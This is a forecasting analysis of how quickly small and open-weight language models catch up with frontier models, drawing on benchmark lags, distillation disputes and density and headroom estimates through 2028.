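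OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated 100 to 150 tokens a second for each user, compared with about 55 at most for GPT-4 Turbo. A lower profit margin could explain the lower price but not the higher speed.

Erdil then calculated how fast and cheaply GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it would run on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. GPT-4o's price and speed were consistent with a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though Erdil warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of two. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain because that model produced only about 60 tokens a second and the estimate assumes that Anthropic charged well above cost.

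Open models provide firmer evidence because their sizes are public. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outscored the original GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis's index.

Erdil gave four reasons for the change. After ChatGPT, developers had to serve far more users than they had expected, which made it worthwhile to overtrain small models and distil large ones into them. The Chinchilla results had favoured smaller models. Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never sees, so cheap and fast tokens became more valuable. Developers had also begun using compute to generate better training text rather than to train larger models.

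The Chinchilla correction could happen only once, and Erdil expected model sizes to grow again. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

Leading open models have grown since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 23 times as many as Mistral Large 2 and more than GPT-4 is thought to have had. Active size has grown much less, because Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its parameters for each token. The forecast is hard to check for closed models, since the estimate from factual recall for GPT-5.5 ranges from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. The best models therefore seem to have shrunk for only a year or two, while the size needed for a given score kept falling.

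### Large and small models from the same company

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that Sol nearly matches Astra on programming, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that Sol matches Astra on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. On a computer-use test, Sol comes within 2.1 points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost per task. Astra leads on a test of scientific work with 68.1%, but costs $23.80 per task to Sol's $5.47. OpenAI chose these tests, and a model's size can't be inferred from its price, so these results are better evidence of falling costs than of shrinking models.

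Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 likewise only roughly matched the older Claude Opus 5.5 on some security tests, but Anthropic has not published the models' sizes, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a smaller model matching a larger one.

Developers also rarely disclose whether they distilled a particular closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, but it doesn't name any.

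Scores from Epoch AI show how far OpenAI's budget models have trailed the larger models they accompanied.

| Date | Smaller model | ECI | Larger model | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 146.9 | o3 | 147.3 | 0.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 mini | 145.6 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 4.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 7.4 |

In eleven months the larger models gained almost nine points and the smaller ones less than two. Each score is uncertain by several points, and OpenAI may have used the efficiency gains to make the mini models cheaper instead of better. Even so, the table is a reason not to generalize from Sol, because a company can choose how closely its small model follows its large one.

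### How researchers measure the lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best open models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card. It assumed 4-bit weights and 8,000 tokens of text, which limited the open models to about 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090. Epoch fitted a straight line to each group's record scores and measured the gap between the lines in months. The open models lagged by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences.

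Some of that progress came from the newer card, which holds a larger model. The 8,000-token assumption is also generous to reasoning models. With 20,000 tokens, the stored intermediate results take up about 15 gigabytes instead of 6.6, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters on the newer card.

A more recent model suggests a lag near the upper end of this range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, few enough to run on an RTX 5090. It scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026, below the 147.3 that o3 reached ten months earlier.

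Other studies compare closed models with open-weight ones of any size. They measure how quickly competitors catch up rather than how quickly models shrink, because an open-weight model can be enormous, as Kimi K3 is. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January 2023 to October 2025 with earlier closed models and found an average lag of three months. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months.

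Both figures depend on a lenient rule. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. The 2026 study counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When the researchers instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

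Lags are also longer on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models* measures the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 on private ones, probably because open-model developers train more heavily for public tests. Faulty hosting, which can lower scores, could also explain part of the difference, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret.

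The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short computer security tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the next version, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own index of security tests. Epoch also found a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

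### A model of the lag

Suppose that small models trail the frontier by a constant time L. If F(t) is the best score of any model at time t and S(t) is the best score of a small model, then

S(t) = F(t − L)

The gap in points equals whatever progress the frontier made during the last L. If the frontier improves at a steady rate r,

gap = r × L

With 14 ECI points a year and a lag of four months, the gap is 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points.

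If small models match the frontier after a fixed delay L, a jump at the frontier widens the performance gap at once, and the small models make the same jump L later. If the frontier then stays at the same level for longer than L, the gap closes, even though the small models are catching up no faster than before. A change in the gap therefore doesn't show that the delay has changed.

In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4's score on the Artificial Analysis index after only 3.4 months. But Claude Fable 5, which had just come out, scored nine points higher than both.

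For early 2026, Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11, so 4.7 points is clearly too low. The lenient rule explains most of the difference. With the strict lag of six months, the model predicts a gap of 7 points. A gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of almost seven months. The October 2025 figures are even harder to reconcile, because a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points would require the frontier to gain 28 points a year. For projecting the ECI, six to seven months is a better estimate of the open-weight lag than four.

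The model also fits Qwen 3.5 Flash. At 14 points a year, a ten-month lag implies a gap of about 12 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 11.8 points higher.

### Whether the 2024 jump reached small models

The scores in Epoch AI's consumer-card study make it possible to follow the arrival of reasoning models. The table takes four record scores on the Artificial Analysis index and finds the first model with no more than 33 billion parameters that matched each one. (Those from 2024 were slightly too large for the best card of that year.)

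| Score | Frontier model | First small model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 6.6 months |
| 30 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 6.5 months |
| 43 | o1-mini, September 2024 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 5.7 months |
| 52 | o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, July 2025 version | 7.8 months |

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 reached small models after about the same delay as earlier, smaller gains. The frontier rose 22 points in just under seven months. Small models later gained almost the same amount in eight months, mostly between November 2024 and March 2025. The jump is less visible in their scores because they were already improving quickly, from 13 points in April 2024 to 26 in September.

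Four scores on one index can't establish a constant lag, and small models reached these scores in different ways. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, eleven weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview and before DeepSeek published R1. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model raised the small-model record from 32 to 41 as soon as R1 came out. OpenAI's first reasoning models included a small one, o1-mini, from the start. The half-year delay is therefore mostly the time other companies needed to learn the method, since developers that had a reasoning model could make a smaller one very quickly.

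There is no reason to expect the model of catch-up time to hold for every ability. Language models of a fixed size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts, so a small model may trail a large one at this for many years.

### Whether the lag is changing

The next table applies the strict rule to five strong open models, using scores from Epoch AI. The lag starts at the release of the first record-setting closed model that the open model failed to match. The gap is the difference in score between the open model and the best closed model on the day the open model came out.

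| Open model | Release | ECI | Closed model it fell short of | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 months | 2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 months | 7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 6 points |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.0 months | 8 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 6 points |

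The lag went from 3.3 months to 7.5 and then moved between 5 and 8. Some of this movement is noise. GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score by less than a tenth of a point. If it had tied, its lag would have been six months instead of eight, because the next closed record came two months after GPT-5. So a real change of a month or two would be almost impossible to detect.

This may be why two studies from 2026 disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era. It divides the record into early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, open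 models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agentic era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

The two studies disagree on when DeepSeek matched o1-preview. The first counted a lag of 4.3 months because R1 passed several of o1-preview's scores on individual benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues average several benchmarks, and R1 was still 12 points behind on that average, so they counted 8.5 months, until DeepSeek released an improved version in May 2025. The lag therefore appears to have grown since then if the starting figure is 4.3 months, but to have shrunk if it is 8.5. The claim that the lag halved also rests on only three eras, and a drop from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6 is somewhat less than a halving.

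Cloutier and colleagues also observe that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A constant time lag would produce this pattern, since the gap would open whenever the frontier jumped and close while it moved slowly. Open models caught up with GPT-4o in late 2024 after a long period in which closed models had improved little.

The measured gap between models can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 about a month after Fable's release on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for agentic work, yet they still prefer Fable for their own work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts Kimi K3 with an estimate that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave ten weeks before its release. He put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 doesn't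 refute that estimate, because the benchmarks on which it rivalled American models measure other skills. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

### Learning from a competitor's model

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based this on internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, but didn't publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in making the accusation, because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China.

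According to Anthropic, DeepSeek collected Claude's answers and also had it grade other answers, which can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished ones. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, competitors can start using a better model as a teacher almost as soon as it is released, and most of the lag comes from the training that follows.

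The three campaigns differed enormously in scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek would have obtained little more than 1 billion. The paper also estimates that distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, so distillation from Claude could have contributed much more to MiniMax's models than to DeepSeek's.

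According to the same essay, distillation probably reduces the compute a company needs several-fold, but not enough to make up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage that many Chinese and open-model companies face. The evidence is patchy. For instance, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. The reduction is largest for narrow skills such as mathematics. A company that wants its model to reason well across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

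Others give distillation less credit. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that copying from American models contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments. Kimi K3's high scores are consistent with either explanation. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, argues that distillation explains only part of the success of Chinese open models but shortens the expensive last step from a strong base model to one near the frontier. If so, distillation would greatly shorten the lag while contributing only a small part of a model's ability.

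### What restricting the strongest models would change

Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding a model's reasoning or offering their best models only to selected customers. As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that distillation cuts the training compute a company needs to a third, and that the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated. Without that saving, the company would reach each score about seven months later (ln 3 / ln 6 = 0.61 years). Seven months is probably near the upper end of the likely delay, because the company could still learn from older closed models and from open ones such as Kimi K3.

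Restrictions would also leave competitors other ways to catch up. Competitors copied the idea of reasoning models within months of o1, largely from public information and their own experiments. Restrictions wouldn't hold back a company's own small models, because the company can use an unreleased model as the teacher. If developers keep their best models private, the cheap models they sell could stay close to the frontier while everyone else's fall further behind.

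Measured lags would then become less informative, because they compare only models that outsiders can test. These lags already leave out the time between training and release. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and guess that Anthropic held the model behind Fable 5 for about 114 days before release. If the lag were counted from the end of training, open models would be roughly four to seven months further behind.

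Even a lag of a few months matters for security. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities in an open model without safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

Cyber capabilities also provide the next test of whether the lag is constant. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and AISI cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open model should match those jumps by about November. GLM-5.3 was already available in August, so if its lag of six to seven months is counted from its release, it had only reached the level of early 2026,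 before the jumps.

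## What past shrinking suggests for the next two years

By the end of 2028, a model might need as few as 260 million parameters or as many as 17 billion to match today's 30-billion-parameter models. The low figure comes from extending the densing law, and the high one from adding up cautious estimates of what known methods can still contribute. The lag between small models and the frontier can be used to forecast how good a model of fixed size will become. It implies that a model running on one gaming graphics card will match GPT-6 Astra by about July 2027.

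### Extending the density trend

Under the densing law, capability density doubles every 3.5 months, or about 11-fold a year. Two years contain 6.9 such doublings, so the size needed becomes

30 billion / 2^(24 / 3.5) = 30 billion / 116 ≈ 260 million

It would be 2.8 billion at the end of 2027. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), the Tsinghua team's first paper on the subject, estimated 95 days, which would lower the 2028 figure to about 150 million.

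Reasoning models, which the law's data left out, have kept pace with it so far. In Epoch AI's data on consumer-card models, the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in January 2025 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Four months later, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from an improved R1 scored 61% and 74%. The size fell fourfold, while the law predicts a 2.3-fold drop. In February 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion parameters, came within a point of the ECI score that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had reached seven months earlier. That is a 6.7-fold drop, while the law predicts a fourfold one. Two hand-picked pairs can't establish a rate, but they give no sign that the trend had stopped by early 2026.

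The second year is much harder to believe. Under the Chinchilla law with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, matching a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens takes at least 17 billion parameters, even with unlimited text. Better training text, methods and teacher models would have to supply the remaining 67-fold reduction in two years. Factual recall would suffer most. At the rates Li measured, a model 116 times smaller scores about 33 points lower on obscure facts, and two years of progress would recover only 3 of those points.

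Density also stops working as a measure for very strong models. Xiao and colleagues calculate effective size from reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens, and this limited text restricts how low the loss can go, even for an infinitely large reference model. Under the Chinchilla law, a 200-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens would have a loss below that limit, which would make its density infinite. Xiao's team uses a curve with different constants, so the exact limit may differ, but researchers would probably need new reference models to follow the trend to 2028.

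A 2.8-billion-parameter model could plausibly match today's 30-billion-parameter models in mathematics by the end of 2027, but a 260-million-parameter model doing so on any broad test by the end of 2028 is implausible.

### Applying the lag to the frontier's recent slope

If small models reach each frontier score after a constant lag of L months, their score at the end of 2028 is the frontier's score L months earlier. The frontier trend line stood at 168.0 ECI points in the week of 9 November 2026 and was rising by 14 points a year. The end of 2028 is 25.7 months after that week, so

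small-model score = 168.0 + 14 × (25.7 − L) / 12

Qwen 3.5 Flash trailed the frontier by about ten months. If that lag holds, a small model would score 186 at the end of the two years, when the frontier would be at 198. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on one graphics card, which would put the small model's score between 184 and 191. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so a small model should match it between March and September 2027, or in July if the lag is ten months.

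The frontier's slope affects the small-model forecast more than the lag does. If the slope fell back to 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning training, the small-model score at the end of 2028 would be 176 instead of 186. Doubling the lag from 6 months to 12 would lower that score by only 7 points.

A constant lag also depends on the hardware, since part of the past improvement came from a newer card with more memory. Without another increase in memory, small models might fall further behind.

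Epoch AI found that small open models gained 125 rating points a year on LM Arena, while frontier models gained 80. The small models lagged the frontier by 12.4 months, or about 83 points. If both trends continued, small models would close that gap by mid-2027 and then overtake the frontier. No group of models can overtake the frontier, so at least one of the two rates has to change.

### Adding up the remaining headroom

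A more cautious approach is to estimate how much each known method could still contribute by the end of 2028. The table gives low and high estimates of how many times smaller or cheaper a model could become while performing as well as today's 30-billion-parameter models.

| Source of the gain | Parameters | Memory | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits | 1 | 1 to 2.6 | 1 |
| Sparser models | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3.4 |
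| Better teachers | 1.2 to 4 | 1.2 to 4 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Better data | 1.5 to 4.6 | 1.5 to 4.6 | 1.5 to 4.6 |
| Product | 1.8 to 18 | 1.8 to 48 | 1.8 to 63 |

**Fewer bits.** Moving from 4-bit to ternary weights saves at most another factor of 2.6 in memory, and nothing if accuracy suffers too much.

**Sparser models.** Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 9 times as many total parameters as active ones, and Kimi K2 has 31 times as many. Making Qwen3-30B-A3B as sparse as Kimi K2 would cut its compute per token 3.4-fold but wouldn't save any memory. Epoch AI notes that sparse models do worse than ordinary ones with the same total parameters, so performance would probably fall somewhat.

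The low estimate for better teachers comes from Apple's formulas for distillation during pretraining, in which the best teacher helped a 198-million-parameter student about as much as making it 18% larger. The high estimate comes from the fourfold drop in size between DeepSeek's two distilled models, although part of that drop came from a newer base model.

**Better data.** In the September 2026 experiment with older and newer web text, six years of better data cut training compute 12-fold. At that rate, two years would cut it 2.3-fold. A developer who shrinks the model and the training text by the same factor would shrink each by the square root of this, or 1.5-fold. The high estimate uses Epoch AI's best guess that all software improvements together cut training compute tenfold a year. If data accounts for two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale, as in the experiment, the model would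 shrink 4.6-fold in two years.

Multiplying the factors for parameters gives a size between 1.6 billion and 17 billion. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 5 billion, a 2.4-fold fall each year. A 30-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB in MXFP4, so the product for memory gives a range of 0.3 GB to 9 GB. Multiplying the high estimates together probably overstates the shrinking, because Epoch AI counts distillation among the improvements in data, and Gundlach and colleagues found that separate gains combine to less than their product. But the table also leaves out methods not yet invented, which could shrink models further.

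### Why the forecasts disagree

The density forecast assumes that whatever made models smaller before will keep doing so at the same rate, with no limit on how small they can get. The headroom forecast assumes that no new methods will appear as the gains from known ones run out. A similar list of methods from early 2024 would have left out reasoning training, which produced one of the largest gains of the period.

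The lag forecast doesn't specify why small models improve, and all of its uncertainty is about how fast the frontier will advance. It also implies that a small model will match Kimi K3 sooner than the density forecast does. Under the densing law, a 30-billion-parameter model would need 23 months to match a model of Kimi K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters. But if Kimi K3 trails the frontier by six or seven months, like other leading open models, and small models trail it by ten, a small model should match Kimi K3 in three or four months.

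Large open models such as Kimi K2 probably cause this mismatch because they get little training for their size. A much smaller model with more training would perform as well, so a small model can match one of them without a new way of storing ability in fewer parameters.

For a model that runs on one graphics card, the lag forecast is the most useful of the three, since it uses recent scores and doesn't require guessing the model's effective size. For much smaller models, such as those on phones, the headroom forecast is safer. Neither forecast is much help in predicting factual recall, which will probably depend more on search than on shrinking.

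### How earlier forecasts fared

In December 2024, Xiao and colleagues expected the densing law to hold for "a considerable period". They wrote that developers should expect a model with comparable performance and lower running costs about three months after each release. They have been roughly right about size so far, at least for reasoning. Some releases also met the three-month expectation on cost, including GPT-5.6 Luna on some benchmarks.

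Their extrapolation of costs did much worse. They found that the price of GPT-3.5's performance fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to 7.5 cents in August 2024, halving every 2.6 months. Had that continued, the price would have been under two hundredths of a cent by July 2026. But Zhu found that the lowest price for a model above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 1.6-fold a year. A single step, from $20 to the roughly $2 that OpenAI charged for GPT-3.5 Turbo, also accounts for 41% of the earlier fall to 7.5 cents on a logarithmic scale.

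Epoch AI's August 2025 claim that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year has held up reasonably well. Ten months after o3 came out, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 2.4 ECI points below it. At 14 points a year, small models would close that gap in another two months, for a total lag of about a year. But Epoch AI based its claim on different tests, and it warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

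Epoch AI's review of 2025 predicted that any existing capability would soon be very cheap if the price trends held. The prediction is too vague to score because it gives no date or price. Zhu's market index didn't fall in the first half of 2026, while Emberson and Roodman's measure of the lowest cost of completing a task kept falling about 13-fold a year, so both supporters and critics of the prediction could claim to be right.

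It is too early to judge Erdil's more precise forecast, that the largest models would probably grow less than tenfold over three years, because that period ends in December 2027. Kimi K3 is only about 1.6 times the estimated size of GPT-4, but closed models may be larger.

These forecasts were most accurate about how soon a small model would match a large one and least accurate about prices. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) makes a similar prediction, that open developers will keep pace on well-established benchmarks. It calls it surprising that the gap has not grown, given how much more compute the leading closed developers have. If this prediction is right, open models' lag on such benchmarks should stay roughly constant, though they may trail further on private tests.

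### What could slow the trend

A pause in training stronger models would affect small models only after the lag. A six-month pause that ended by early 2028 would lower small models' scores at the end of that year by 7 points. A pause that began in March 2028 wouldn't affect them until 2029. If a developer finished a stronger model but didn't release it, the effect on its own small models would be smaller, because it could still use the stronger model to train them.

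Slower growth in training compute could slow shrinking more, because some of the most important efficiency gains increase with scale. Forethought suggests that efficiency might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. Capability density would then double every seven months instead of every 3.5, and matching today's 30-billion-parameter models in 2028 would take 2.8 billion parameters instead of 260 million. But models improved during a year when training compute grew little, so this estimate may be too pessimistic.

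Developers could also run short of good data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. It argues that a shortage of quantity matters least, because efficiency gains by definition let a model learn as much from less compute and data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

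Data quality may become a bigger problem once models surpass human experts. Developers now improve their training data by filtering the web, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into training tasks. These methods all rely on what people already know or have made. Beyond expert level, AI systems have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking longer about each problem. Data coverage also suffers when AI systems invent new research methods. Current models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it, and a new invention would start with almost none.

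Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because they would lengthen each new step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If lack of data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates. But if the delay compounds, so that the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, each takes about 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant proportion but no measurements. Its best evidence is that data in many areas has already approached the level of human experts, apparently without a slowdown.

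A shortage of expert data would affect small models later than large ones, since small models can learn from a teacher model that has already overcome it. Forethought's argument also concerns progress after AI systems match human researchers. Forethought accepts that before then, a lack of data about research work could cause significant delays.

### What could speed it up

A new training method could bring several months of progress at once. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models were worth about a tenfold gain in training efficiency on tests such as GPQA and MATH. That equals a full year of progress at Epoch's best guess for the usual rate. The first reasoning models also started 4.7 ECI points above the old trend. A similar jump before March 2028 would raise the lag forecast for the end of 2028 from 186 to about 191, and the forecast would rise further if the slope also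 increased again.

AI systems that do AI research could change the rate of progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when this would produce a software intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating even with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems' contribution depends on their capability, which is the share of research tasks they can do, and their efficiency, which is how much work they do per unit of compute on those tasks.

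Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Shrinking models improves efficiency because a company can run more copies of a smaller model on the same chips.

For efficiency, the condition comes down to a ratio:

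efficiency returns = yearly growth in efficiency / yearly growth in research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are natural logarithms, so efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold. A ratio above 1 means doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is more than enough for the next doubling. The ratio's 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and the equivalent ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

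Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80%. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The accelerating outcome occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the inputs are too weak to support one.

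The central estimate of the ratio, 1.07, depends on how Tadepalli weighted four earlier results. The fall in the price of a given GPQA Diamond score, after adjusting for hardware, gives a rate of 1.17 and counts for half. Three studies of training efficiency give 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, and each counts for a sixth. With equal weights, the average rate would be 0.79 and the ratio 0.92, below the threshold. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year would give a ratio of 2.7, above the top of Tadepalli's interval, though it covers training rather than the cost of running a model.

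The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could hold back research even if AI systems supplied unlimited labour. Epoch AI's post suggests that such limits make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out, and gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

### Markers for 2027 and 2028

A few measurements would show whether progress stays steady or comes in jumps. The thresholds below follow from the rates and past jumps described above. Using them requires first converting the older ECI scores to the scale that Epoch AI adopted in November 2026.

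| Measurement | Date | Steady progress | Progress in jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model with at most 40 billion parameters to match GPT-6 Astra's ECI score | 2027 | Between March and September | Well before or after those months |
| Share of the frontier's two-year ECI gain that comes from its best six months | End of 2028 | Below 35% | 45% or more, as if late 2024 had repeated |
| Smallest open model to match Qwen 3.5 Flash's ECI score, recorded every quarter | End of 2027 | Similar percentage falls in most quarters | One quarter supplies more than half the fall on a logarithmic scale |
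| Lowest cost of completing a fixed set of tasks | End of 2027 | About a 3.6-fold fall in each half-year | More than half of the year's fall within two months |

The quarterly record of model sizes would also help to choose between the forecasts. Qwen 3.5 Flash had 35 billion parameters in February 2026. From that starting point, the density trend gives about 450 million parameters at the end of 2027, while the middle of the headroom forecast gives 7 billion. A result below 2 billion would favour the density trend.

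Li's factual questions can show whether developers have found a way to store more knowledge in each parameter. Scores for models of a fixed size would rise by 31 points over two years under the densing law, but by 3 points at the rate Li measured. A gain of more than 8 points would exceed the top of Li's confidence interval.

A jump at the frontier in 2027 would directly test how long small models take to catch up. They should make a jump of about the same size 6 to 12 months later. If they make it within weeks, access to a strong teacher matters more than the time other companies need to learn a new method. If they haven't made it after a year, the new ability may depend on model size.
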